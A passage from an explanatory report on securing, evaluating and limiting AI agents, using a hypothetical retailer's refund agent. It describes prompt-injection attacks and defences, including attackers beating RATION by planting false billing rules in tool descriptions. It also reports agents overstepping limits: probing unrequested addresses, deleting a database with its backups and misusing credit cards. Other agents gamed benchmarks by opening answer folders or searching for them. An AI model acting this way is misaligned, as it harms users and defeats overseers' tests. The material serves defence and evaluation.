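(The 63% in the first row matches the filter example by coincidence.) Every measured figure is below the calculated one, probably because attacks succeed easily in some test scenarios and hardly ever in others, so later attempts mostly repeat the earlier results. The lower figures are less reassuring for any one company than they look, because a 2% average could mean that every deployment has a small chance of being breached, or that almost anyone who tries can breach one deployment in fifty. The retailer does not know which kind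 it has.

### How defences have held up

Testing defences against fixed lists of known attacks has given misleading results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

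*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets. The attacker revised its approach over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks in all. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but a filter in ordinary code, which checked the model's responses before delivery, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. A program that is given the secret can search for it in a response, but a retailer has no comparable way to search for an undeserved refund.

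The security firm Gray Swan tested agents in a large public competition, working with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, in 41 scenarios involving business tools, code repositories and computer screens. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text in something the agent will read, such as an email to the refund agent. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Some attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

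Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to provoke. Real attackers seldom have this much information, so Dziemian and colleagues present the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The rates also depend on who is attacking. Opus 4.5 failed on 0.5% of attempts in the competition and 4.7% in the Gray Swan test in the table above.

Newer models resist attacks much better, though not uniformly. On the general test, attackers beat Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from outside Anthropic, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 models resist attacks typed directly into a chat better than those that arrive through tools and outside content, which is how attacks would reach the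 refund agent. Resistance also depends on the setting. Opus 4.6 often gave way when operating a screen, but it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat.

The best result so far concerns web browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of future attacks, the result would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 2.3%. Attackers don't choose their attacks at random, so the rate could be higher. Anthropic also ran or commissioned these tests of its own product. David C's argument still holds because it is about whether protection can be guaranteed, while these figures measure how often attacks succeed. If that rate keeps falling, the lack of a guarantee will matter less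 for an agent that handles $200 refunds than for one that can delete a database.

### Sorting the OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community led by a nonprofit foundation, publishes top-ten lists that many security programmes use as a baseline. In December 2025 it released one for AI agents. Announcing it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) claim that once AI began taking actions, "the nature of security changed forever". To test that claim, the table pairs each entry with the most similar older security risk. The meanings follow the short definitions in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, but OWASP does not sort its entries this way, and a few could reasonably be placed elsewhere.

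| Entry | Meaning | Nearest older problem | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone tampers with a third-party tool, plugin or update | Tampered software packages | Familiar |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | Unauthenticated network traffic | Familiar |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | The confused deputy | Worse |
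| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits credentials or trust the agent has inherited | Service accounts with too much access | Worse |
| Unexpected code execution | Code the agent writes or runs compromises the system | Remote code execution | Worse |
| Cascading failures | One fault spreads through agents and tools | Outages in linked services | Worse |
| Human–agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | Phishing | Worse |
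| Goal hijack | Planted text redirects the agent | SQL injection, without its repair | New |
| Memory and context poisoning | Someone corrupts what the agent stores, which biases later decisions | Malicious text stored in a database | New |
| Rogue agents | The agent drifts, or an attacker compromises it, and it acts beyond its intended scope | The dishonest or careless employee | Partly new |

The known remedies for the five entries marked "worse" still apply, but they must cover more. An over-privileged service account is dangerous in any system, but conventional software uses its access only in ways a programmer wrote down, whereas an agent may find a use for any permission it holds. In response, OWASP proposes the principle of "least agency", which Aikido, a security vendor, summarises as granting only the minimum autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. This extends least privilege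 by also limiting how much the agent may decide alone. For the refund agent, least privilege means it has no access to the payroll, and least agency means any claim above $200 goes to a person.

Memory poisoning is a new problem only because goal hijack is. If a model could reliably separate instructions from data, a poisoned memory would just be a false record, which is a familiar problem. The two new problems on the list are therefore the missing boundary between instructions and data, and agents that do harm on their own. The second may involve no attacker, even though the list was written for security teams. For this entry, Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe misalignment and self-directed action, and cite an incident involving a coding agent that they call the "Replit meltdown".

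### Access control by accumulated risk

Most access control checks whether a user may take a particular action. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) argue that this check suits people better than agents. Companies give employees broad permissions because most employees act in good faith, fear the consequences if they don't, and can do only so much in an hour. An agent works at machine speed and isn't deterred by consequences. It can also do harm through a series of steps that are each permitted. For example, planted text can make it repeatedly restart a service it is allowed to restart, until nobody can use the service.

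RATION instead limits the total risk an agent can take on during a task. The idea goes back to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, but few organisations adopted it. In RATION, a language model first reads the user's request and extracts explicit limits, such as who may receive an email or how much the agent may spend in total. The system then adds limits from past runs of similar tasks: a list of permitted tools, and thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact an outsider, and the amount of text processed. Each threshold is normally set at the 95th percentile of past runs.

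Ordinary code then checks every call and blocks any that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool that isn't on the list. If a call would cross one of the thresholds, the code holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises that threshold by half to avoid interrupting constantly.

Du and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, compared RATION with 13 other defences on four sets of simulated tasks. The hardest set, DTap, covers 14 fields of work. They used GPT-5.4 on DTap and the older GPT-4.1 on the other three, and based the limits for each task on past runs of other tasks.

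| Task set | Attacks that succeed: no defence | With RATION | Tasks completed under attack: no defence | With RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

Some other defenses stopped more attacks than RATION but sharply reduced how many tasks agents completed. One that restricts the agent's tools cut the share of successful attacks on DTap to 11.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell to 27.3%. When not under attack, agents using RATION completed about as many tasks as undefended ones.

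The accumulated thresholds, the paper's most original part, contributed less than the explicit limits. On AgentDyn, limits taken from the user's request cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of permitted tools lowered it to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds lowered it to 1.4%. In DTap's telecoms tasks, the first two steps cut the rate from 42.3% to 6.4%, and the thresholds did not lower it further. Some of the explicit limits are themselves running totals, so accumulation did help. But much of the gain came from writing down what the user had authorised and enforcing it in code, which a security engineer would recognise as least privilege applied to a single task.

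Du and colleagues also let two automated attackers study RATION and make up to 200 tries per telecoms task. Their success rates were 12.0% and 15.7%. Every successful attack altered the descriptions that tell the agent what its tools do. In one, the agent correctly looked up a bill of $75.89 but reported it as $80 because a description contained a false billing rule. RATION treats tool descriptions as trustworthy and does not check what the agent writes in its answer. When the researchers restored the descriptions from a trusted copy before each run, both rates fell to 1.2%. Checking that nobody has tampered with a component is standard supply-chain security, so an existing practice worked here.

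RATION also assumes that the user's request can be trusted and that everything the agent reads afterwards cannot. That assumption is hard to apply to the refund agent, because the request and the untrusted text are the same email. A limit extracted from that email might authorise a payment to whatever account the sender names. The retailer would have to take its limits from its own records, for example that a refund may not exceed the price paid and must go back to the original card. This is feasible and stops the most lucrative attacks, but a customer could still persuade the agent to refund a jacket she has worn for a year.

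### Harm without an attacker

Du and colleagues ran two further tests in which nobody attacked. In the first, the agent needed a web page that did not exist, and the server returned an ordinary "not found" error. An undefended agent did something unsafe in 83.3% of runs, such as probing addresses nobody had asked it to visit. The best of six rival defences reduced this to 25.0%, and RATION reduced it to zero. In the second, a server refused requests because there had been too many, and RATION reduced unsafe behaviour from 11.1% to zero. The percentages suggest a small number of runs, but the agent overstepped even though it had valid access and had read no hostile text.

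RATION helped because the agent broke its limits while trying to get round the error. Many harmful actions stay within such limits. Suppose an honest customer writes that she is returning one of the two jackets she bought, and the refund agent misreads the task and pays her for both. Or suppose the retailer tells the agent to settle complaints in a single reply, and the agent takes this too literally and starts sending $60 to people who only asked where their parcel was. In both cases the agent uses a permission that the retailer deliberately gave it, the amount is under the cap, and the number of calls is normal.

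Microsoft describes a system that is "working as designed" while it takes steps that a person would be unlikely to approve, and blames unclear boundaries, excessive permissions and loosely governed tools. The PocketOS deletion fits this explanation well, because a token allowed far more than the task needed. But narrower permissions would not have saved the retailer the price of the second jacket, because its agent had to be able to refund jackets to be useful.

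OpenAI tests its current flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, separately for resistance to prompt injection and for how often it takes destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions or deleting data. In its safety overview for the model, OpenAI says that Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol in both. The two kinds of harm need different measurements, and an agent could do well on one and badly on the other. For attacks, the retailer wants to know the worst email anyone could write, while for honest mistakes it wants the error rate over the emails customers actually send. The refund cap limits the damage in both cases, because it applies whatever the reason for the payment.

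### Is the agent just another insider?

Companies have long dealt with insiders who cause losses using valid permissions. Security vendors now describe AI agents in the same terms. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes rogue agents as "autonomous insider threats", and a headline on Microsoft's security blog calls agents "your newest insiders". Both companies sell products to address this risk, so their use of the label is weak evidence that it fits, but the comparison is still worth examining.

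There is a good case that existing practice covers the problem. Insider-risk programmes usually deal with careless employees as well as dishonest ones, such as a clerk who misreads the refund policy. Many of the controls work regardless of motive. For example, one person approves a payment that another prepared, a program rejects a second refund on the same order, and auditors check a random sample each month. Any of these could catch the payment for two jackets. A fraud team may even be better placed than a security team to control the refund agent, because it already examines valid payments for signs that they should not have been made.

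The argument that those controls don't carry over rests on how they find and discourage bad behaviour. Fear of dismissal restrains a clerk but not an agent. Fraud investigators look for a link between the employee and whoever received the money, but an agent's mistakes send money to strangers at random. Software that flags unusual behaviour compares it with a normal pattern, and if an agent has misread the policy since its first day, the mistake is part of that pattern. If one of ten clerks misreads the policy, her refunds stand out against those of the other nine, but when a single agent handles all the mail, there are no other refunds to compare with its own.

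The limits, approvals and audits therefore carry over, while deterrence and comparison with colleagues mostly do not. Audits also catch a misreading only after the agent has made payments based on it. A retailer would have a new clerk work through some old cases before giving her access to the payment system. Testing an agent in a similar way is part of evaluation.

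## What do evaluation and infrastructure add?

An engineer can read a conventional refund program's code to find out whether it can pay the same claim twice. This doesn't work for an AI agent, because its code only passes the email to a language model and carries out whatever action comes back. The choice of action depends on billions of numbers inside the model that nobody can read as rules, so the retailer has to run the agent on many cases and count the outcomes. Evaluators do this with test emails before release and with a random sample of real requests afterwards, and they add each failure they find to the next round of tests.

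Evaluation estimates how often the refund agent goes wrong. Infrastructure limits what the agent can do when it does.

### Twelve measurements instead of one

Most tests of agents measure only the share of tasks completed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which Princeton University researchers presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, sets out twelve reliability metrics in four groups. The researchers took the groups from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers measure reliability separately from average performance. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

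| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of its five runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | How similar the mix of actions is from run to run |
| Consistency | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is from run to run |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are |
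| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools fail, divided by the normal rate |
| Robustness | Environment | Success rate when data formats and field names change, divided by the normal rate |
| Robustness | Wording | Success rate on paraphrased instructions, divided by the normal rate |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure, over all such pairs |
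| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations that occur |

Suppose the retailer gives its agent the same email five times. If the agent handles it correctly four times, p is 0.8 and the outcome score is 0.36. If it fails all five times, the score is the maximum of 1. The high score makes sense because a fault that appears every time is much easier to find than one that comes and goes.

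The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. The researchers exclude safety from this average because a good score on the other measures could hide a rare disaster.

### Did reliability rise with accuracy?

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds, so it matches the refund agent more closely. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because an earlier team had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, paraphrased the instructions, deliberately made tools fail and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

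They conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists accuracy scores from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability rose with accuracy up to a point. The six most accurate agents also have the six highest reliability scores, but their reliability stays between 0.84 and 0.87 while their accuracy ranges from 66.5% to 80.0%. Consistency improved least. An agent with 27.6% accuracy scores 0.76 for consistency, and one with 71.1% accuracy scores 0.72.

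Much of the gain in overall reliability came from the Brier score, which depends on accuracy, although the researchers describe their metrics as independent of it. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would score 0.43 if it were right 30% of the time and 0.83 if it were right 80% of the time, without getting any better at telling which answers were wrong. Part of the small rise in reliability is therefore just the rise in accuracy counted again, which supports the researchers' conclusion.

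Discrimination matters more to the retailer, which might plan to send the agent's least confident decisions to a person. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The most accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.54, and the highest score is 0.75. With a score near 0.5, sending the least confident tenth of decisions to staff would catch only about a tenth of the mistakes.

On τ-bench, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and severe violations were rare. These results come from a small number of tasks, with one software setup per task set, and GPT-4o, an older model, judged the violations. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and developers have since released stronger ones.

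In *New Paper*, an article on an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider how they could be wrong. Reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. For unsupervised high-stakes work, they think that would require between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, which for the refund agent means between ten failures a month and one every ten months. They also concede that agents would reach perfect reliability in three years if the trend they measured continued in a straight line, but they don't expect this because they think each tenfold cut in failures will be about as hard as the last.

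### How many clean trials rule out a rare harm?

Suppose the retailer tests its agent on 300 emails and sees no severe failure, such as sending a large refund to a stranger. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

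For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%, so at 10,000 requests a month there could still be about 100 severe failures a month. To bound the rate at one a month, or one in 10,000, the retailer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, equal to three months of its real traffic. A single failure in those trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 a month, and the retailer would need roughly 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to one.

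Repeating the same emails is a poor way to reach 30,000. If the retailer runs 300 emails 100 times each and the agent gives the same result for an email every time, the retailer still has evidence about only 300 emails.

The arithmetic also limits what the Princeton tests can show. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 runs per model, so even if a model never failed, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 2.3%. The real bound would be higher because the runs repeat the same tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* matches three known failures, including an unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent, to metrics that could have given early warning. Early warning is plausible if the failures were common, but a failure that happens once in 1,000 tasks has only a 26% chance of appearing in 300 trials.

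Targeted testing can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the agent can pay twice only when the payment system is slow to respond, which happens on 1% of requests, or 100 a month. The retailer can run 300 tests with the payment system deliberately slowed. If the agent never pays twice in those tests, the bound is 1% of the 100 slow requests, or one double payment a month, with a hundredth of the trials that untargeted testing would need. This bound holds only if the failure happens nowhere else, so it helps to know how agents tend to fail.

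For some harms, no feasible amount of testing can show that the risk is low enough. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and showing by testing that the rate is no higher would take three billion hours without such a failure. Aircraft makers therefore have to rely heavily on analysing the design. Engineers cannot yet analyse a language model this way, but they can analyse the ordinary code around it.

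### When the test differs from the job

The bound applies only to emails like those in the test. Suppose 5% of real customers forward a long chain of earlier messages, the agent mishandles one in ten of these, and the test contains none. The agent would then make 50 mistakes a month that the test could not reveal, however many emails without such chains were added. Real past emails are a better source than invented ones, though customers may write differently once they learn that a machine reads their mail. The evidence also becomes outdated when the model or its tools change.

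A harder problem arises if a model responds to signs that it is being tested. When researchers at Princeton University audited their own GAIA tests, they found that file paths given to the agents contained the benchmark's name, and that agents could open a folder containing the right answers. In many cases, agents went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The researchers closed these loopholes before publishing the final results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, reports similar behaviour. Its team read the logs and found that some agents searched for the benchmark online instead of doing the task, and others misused credit cards while booking flights.

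These cases show agents taking shortcuts, which is different from behaving more carefully when observed. But a test of the refund agent could easily contain clues that it is a test, such as order numbers that start with "TEST" or a payment system that always responds instantly. If the agent recognised half of the 300 trials as tests and behaved perfectly in those, only the other 150 would be evidence about live use, and the bound would double to 2%. If it recognised all of them, the clean record would put no bound on the live failure rate, and more trials of the same kind would not help.

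The retailer can reduce this problem by replaying real emails against a realistic copy of its systems. It can also compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in random audits of live refunds. A large gap would mean the tests are unrepresentative, whether or not the model recognised them.

### What agent developers disclose

A retailer that buys an agent may find that the developer has published few or no safety results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent general-purpose agents, as of the end of 2025. For 25 of them, the developer disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Only four agents, from three companies, had their own system card, a published account of the system's tests and risks: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer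 Use. Nine agents had published capability scores.

The project's AI Agent Index website gives the same figures, so they describe late 2025, and developers may have disclosed more since. Developers may also have run tests without publishing the results. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

Many developers publish tests of the language model their agent runs on. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer argues that these tests are not enough, because the behaviour that matters for safety also depends on the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies. A test of the model alone cannot show whether the refund agent pays twice when the payment system is slow. Disclosure was weakest for business workflow agents, the category closest to the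 refund agent, with two thirds of the safety information missing. Even full disclosure could not cover the retailer's own refund policy and customers. Rabanser and colleagues advise companies to build evaluations around their own data.

### Controls that do not depend on the model

Infrastructure can limit harm that is too rare to find by testing. The table lists the main controls and how each might work for the refund agent.

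| Control | Use at the retailer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | New versions run on a copy of the order and payment systems | The copy may differ from the real systems |
| Separate agent identity | The agent has its own login, so staff can trace its actions and revoke its access | A login with broad permissions is still dangerous |
| Approval before consequential actions | A person confirms any refund above $200 | Staff may approve without reading |
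| Logs | The system records every email, tool call and payment | Somebody has to look at them |
| Rollback | Engineers restore an earlier version of the agent or its data | Money already paid may be gone |
| Hard limits | The payment system enforces a maximum for each refund and each day | Harm below the limit continues |

Whether a control works depends on the details of its design. At PocketOS, the coding agent deleted the backups together with the database, so rollback was no help. Backups need to be stored where the agent cannot access them with its credentials.

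Not all commercial products have these controls. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 agents had some documented form of isolation and 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four agents that act autonomously had no documented way to stop them.

Suppose the retailer sets a daily refund cap of $2,000. The payment system tracks the day's total and refuses any refund that would take it above the cap. The agent therefore cannot pay out more than $2,000 a day, whatever the model does, so the retailer can lose at most $60,000 through refunds in a 30-day month.

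The $60,000 limit is looser than the one from testing. After 300 clean trials, the upper bound is about 100 wrong refunds a month, or $20,000 at the maximum of $200 each. But that bound holds only if the trials resemble real use and nobody attacks the agent. The $60,000 limit doesn't depend on either assumption. It does depend on the payment system working as designed, which conventional engineers know how to check.

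The agent must also be unable to change the cap. Its login to the payment system should only let it request refunds. If the retailer also uses a coding agent that can edit the payment system's settings, the cap is only as secure as that second agent. The cap must count every way of paying, because an agent that reaches its limit on card refunds might otherwise issue gift vouchers instead.

Timing can also defeat the cap. Suppose the agent handles several emails at once, the day's total is $1,900, and two requests for $100 arrive together. If the payment system checks both against $1,900 before paying either, it will approve both and exceed the cap. To prevent this, it has to reserve each amount before it checks the next. A cap that resets at midnight would also let the agent pay out $4,000 within a few minutes, half just before midnight and half just after. A rolling 24-hour total fixes this.

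A cap has drawbacks even when it works. If legitimate refunds come to $1,500 on a normal day, refunds on a busy day after a holiday could reach the limit by the afternoon and leave honest customers waiting. A fraudster could also use up the allowance every morning. And a limit on money doesn't stop the agent from revealing a customer's address or refusing a refund she deserves.

### Matching risks to controls in Singapore

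A company with many agents needs some way to decide which controls each one requires. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, describe the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, developed at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. (It is separate from the country's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which, according to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), has four broad aims, including bounding risks in advance and making people meaningfully accountable.)

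The framework starts from what an agent can do, such as run code or make business transactions. Each risk in its register combines the part of the system it comes from, a way of failing and the resulting harm. A failure occurs when the agent performs badly, somebody manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions. A central governance team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and drops those below thresholds the company has chosen. Each remaining risk comes with recommended controls. After applying them, the team judges whether the risk that is left is acceptable.

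One risk is that a fraudster's email causes the refund agent to make an undeserved payment. The source is the ability to make transactions, the failure is manipulation and the harm is fraud. The retailer might score this risk 3 for impact and 5 for likelihood. With thresholds of 3 and 4, from one of Khoo and colleagues' examples, it needs controls. LatticeFlow AI's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, a software vendor's copy of the register, lists suitable controls such as human approval that the agent cannot bypass, access limited to the minimum, and numerical limits that halt the agent. The daily refund cap is one such limit. The remaining risk is that a fraudster takes up to $2,000 a day in small refunds.

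Khoo and colleagues work through two invented examples. For a research agent, they narrow 38 possible risks to ten, with 17 controls. For a coding agent with more capabilities and a stricter company behind it, 25 of 48 risks remain. Their method is a practical way to spend more effort on more dangerous agents.

However, the thresholds could exclude risks that matter. If a risk must pass both, a disaster with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 drops off the list, although tests can seldom show that such an event is rare enough to ignore. Some basic controls are compulsory and may cover part of this gap. A small error that happens hundreds of times a month could also drop out, because no single case has much impact. The scores also depend on judgement. Khoo and colleagues give the deletion of database tables a likelihood of 4 out of 5 but call it relatively rare.

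The list of harms suits a government agency better than a retailer. It includes data breaches, crime, offensive content and false information, but no entry clearly covers an accidental payment to the wrong person. The nearest is perhaps "unintended use of applications".

There is also little evidence yet that the controls work. LatticeFlow AI lists 46 risks and 108 controls but says that no mapping from them to tests exists yet. Khoo and colleagues leave empirical validation to future work. Some tests would be easy to write. For the refund cap, an evaluator could request a $2,001 refund on a copy of the payment system and confirm that the system refuses it.

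### Specialisms or services?

Evaluation has the better claim to be a separate specialty. Its basic statistics are old, and medical researchers use the same 3/n rule to judge how common an unseen side effect could be, but applying them to agents is hard even for experts. Nearly half of τ-bench's original airline tasks had errors. An early version of the Princeton study used a faulty consistency formula that gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. The researchers corrected it after four readers independently pointed out the mistake. A good site reliability engineer or security tester would not necessarily know how to avoid these problems.

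The methods also transfer between employers, because anyone can apply the published formulas to a different agent. But an evaluation does not prevent harm by itself. Reliability engineers can use a measured failure rate to set a service level objective, and security staff can use the results to decide which attacks need attention. Princeton University offered its reliability metrics to a US government consultation on agent security, a neighbouring subject. Like hospital pathologists, evaluators have their own expertise, but other professionals act on their results.

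Infrastructure looks more like a service. Logins, approvals, backups and spending limits all existed before AI agents, and platform and payment engineers know how to build them. Evaluation also depends on infrastructure. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team needed hundreds of virtual machines to run 21,730 trials. Some details are new, such as the digital signatures that let a website confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but they extend established methods of proving identity. A platform engineer can enforce the refund cap equally well at $2,000 or $20,000, but choosing the amount is harder because the retailer has to know how often the agent fails, how much fraud to expect and how many honest customers it is willing to keep waiting.

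## Do agent failures fall between the existing specialisms?

No single team at the retailer knows enough to set the daily refund cap. The main argument for a distinct discipline is that the same is true of controlling the agent's risks as a whole. Reliability, security, evaluation and infrastructure depend on one another, so a decision that is sound within one of them can be unsafe for the company.

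Pan and colleagues give an example from maintenance work. An assistant retrieves an outdated repair procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong repair. Someone checking each part separately might find nothing broken.

### One model upgrade

Suppose the supplier replaces the model the refund agent runs on. The retailer had let the agent pay up to $200 without approval because it had completed 300 trials without a severe failure. Those trials tested the old model, so the retailer no longer has good grounds for that limit.

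The evaluators ask for 300 new decisions and want a member of staff to check each one. Meanwhile, the security team lowers the agent's limit to $50. If 30% of requests are for more than that, 100 a day now go to staff. Staff can handle 60 cases a day and spend 20 of those on the evaluators' checks, leaving 40 for customers. The retest therefore takes 15 days, and the queue grows by 60 customers a day, reaching 900 by the end.

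The agent's SLO allows 1% of requests to fail. If a late reply counts as a failure, about 18% now fail, a burn rate of 18, which is well inside Microsoft's critical range. Reliability engineers would normally respond by restricting the agent, and a rule that ties autonomy to the error budget, as in the CASE framework, would restrict it automatically. All 333 daily requests would then go to the same overworked staff, and the queue would grow by nearly 300 a day.

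The new limit also distorts the measurements. Staff who approve the larger refunds also correct them, so the completed payments look better than the agent's decisions were. An engineer who read only the payment record could conclude that the new model is excellent and restore the $200 limit. To prevent this, the platform team has to log what the agent proposed as well as what the retailer paid, and someone has to ask for that log before the retest begins.

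A limit of $100 might be better. If only 10% of requests exceed it, staff receive 33 a day, which they can handle alongside the 20 checks. No queue forms, but the most the retailer can lose on one unapproved refund rises from $50 to $100. That looks like a good tradeoff, but it isn't obvious who can approve it. The security team sets the limit, customer service is responsible for the queue, reliability engineers set the target and the evaluators choose the sample size. If no team can overrule another's objection, the $50 limit will probably stay until someone senior intervenes.

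This is a good reason to give one person authority over the whole agent, but a weaker reason to think there is a new body of knowledge, because the sums are simple. An operations manager could do them once she knew that a model upgrade invalidates old tests and that human approval hides the agent's mistakes. A discipline would need many such facts, written down, tested and organised so that a newcomer could use them.

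### The programme of Pan, Hong and Xie

Pan and colleagues try to organise them in a single reliability programme. They hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. For the refund agent, the retailer might claim that it will handle at least 99% of requests correctly during November. The claim would apply to English-language emails about orders from the past year, with the current model, tools and refund policy and a $200 limit. The retailer would provide its trials and audits as evidence.

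Their definition of failure covers unacceptable ways of reaching a result as well as wrong results. An agent fails if it pays the right refund after looking through another customer's account, or if it reaches the right amount by unsound reasoning, such as inventing a clause in the refund policy. An agent that notices it lacks information and passes the case to a person has succeeded.

Both extensions are sensible but awkward to apply. A model can write out its reasoning, but Pan and colleagues themselves warn that this text may be a justification written afterwards, so a retailer can't rely on it to count failures. Handovers also need some limit, because otherwise an agent that passed every email to staff would count as perfectly reliable.

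Under this programme, whenever the retailer changes a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow, it has to record the change and retest the parts affected. In conventional software, an engineer can often identify those parts by reading the code. But one new sentence in an agent's instructions might change how it handles any email, so the safe assumption is that all earlier test results are out of date. If the retailer changes something every week and a retest takes 15 days, it never has current evidence. It must change the agent less often, test faster, or accept that old results are still partly valid after small changes. Pan and colleagues offer no way to measure how valid those results remain.

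They sort failures into four levels. The examples below apply these to the refund agent.

| Level | Example | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model misreads an order number | Input checks, source checks, monitoring for drift |
| 2. Operational loop | The agent repeats a payment without checking whether the first one went through | Limits on retries, validation, rollback |
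| 3. Conduct | It uses its access to read another customer's records | Least privilege, independent checks on actions, a way to switch it off |
| 4. Network and governance | A second agent on the same model approves the mistake, and no employee has authority to stop either | Independent verification, automatic cut-offs between agents |

Levels 2 and 3 can be hard to tell apart. The engineer asks at level 2 whether the agent ran its checks and stopped when it should have, and at level 3 whether its actions stayed within what someone had authorised. One incident may involve all four levels.

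The existing specialisms correspond loosely to these levels. Evaluators and platform engineers deal mostly with components, site reliability engineers know about runaway retries, and security engineers know about unauthorised access. No specialism clearly covers level 4. It includes technical problems, such as two agents that share a blind spot, and the question of who may stop a running agent, which is usually a manager's concern.

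### Which old methods survive

Pan and colleagues keep nearly all of classical reliability engineering. Some of its terms need a new meaning when the system is an agent.

| Method | Use with agents | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis: a list of ways to fail, with causes and consequences | Engineers do it at all four levels | The list has to include memory, conduct and handovers |
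| Accelerated testing: extra stress to bring out failures sooner | Testers paraphrase requests, break tools and plant hostile text | Stress means difficult input, not heat or vibration |
| Change detection: statistical tests for a shift in behaviour | Engineers watch inputs, errors and overrides | Successive events depend on one another, which breaks a common assumption |
| Recurrent-event models: failure rates for a system that fails repeatedly | Engineers count unsafe actions | Exposure may be tool calls or hours of work |
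| Reliability growth: comparison of failure rates before and after repairs | Engineers compare versions of the agent | A repair may be retraining or a narrower permission |
| Reliability case: a written argument from evidence to claim | The company writes one before it gives the agent more freedom | It expires when the model, its documents or its tools change |

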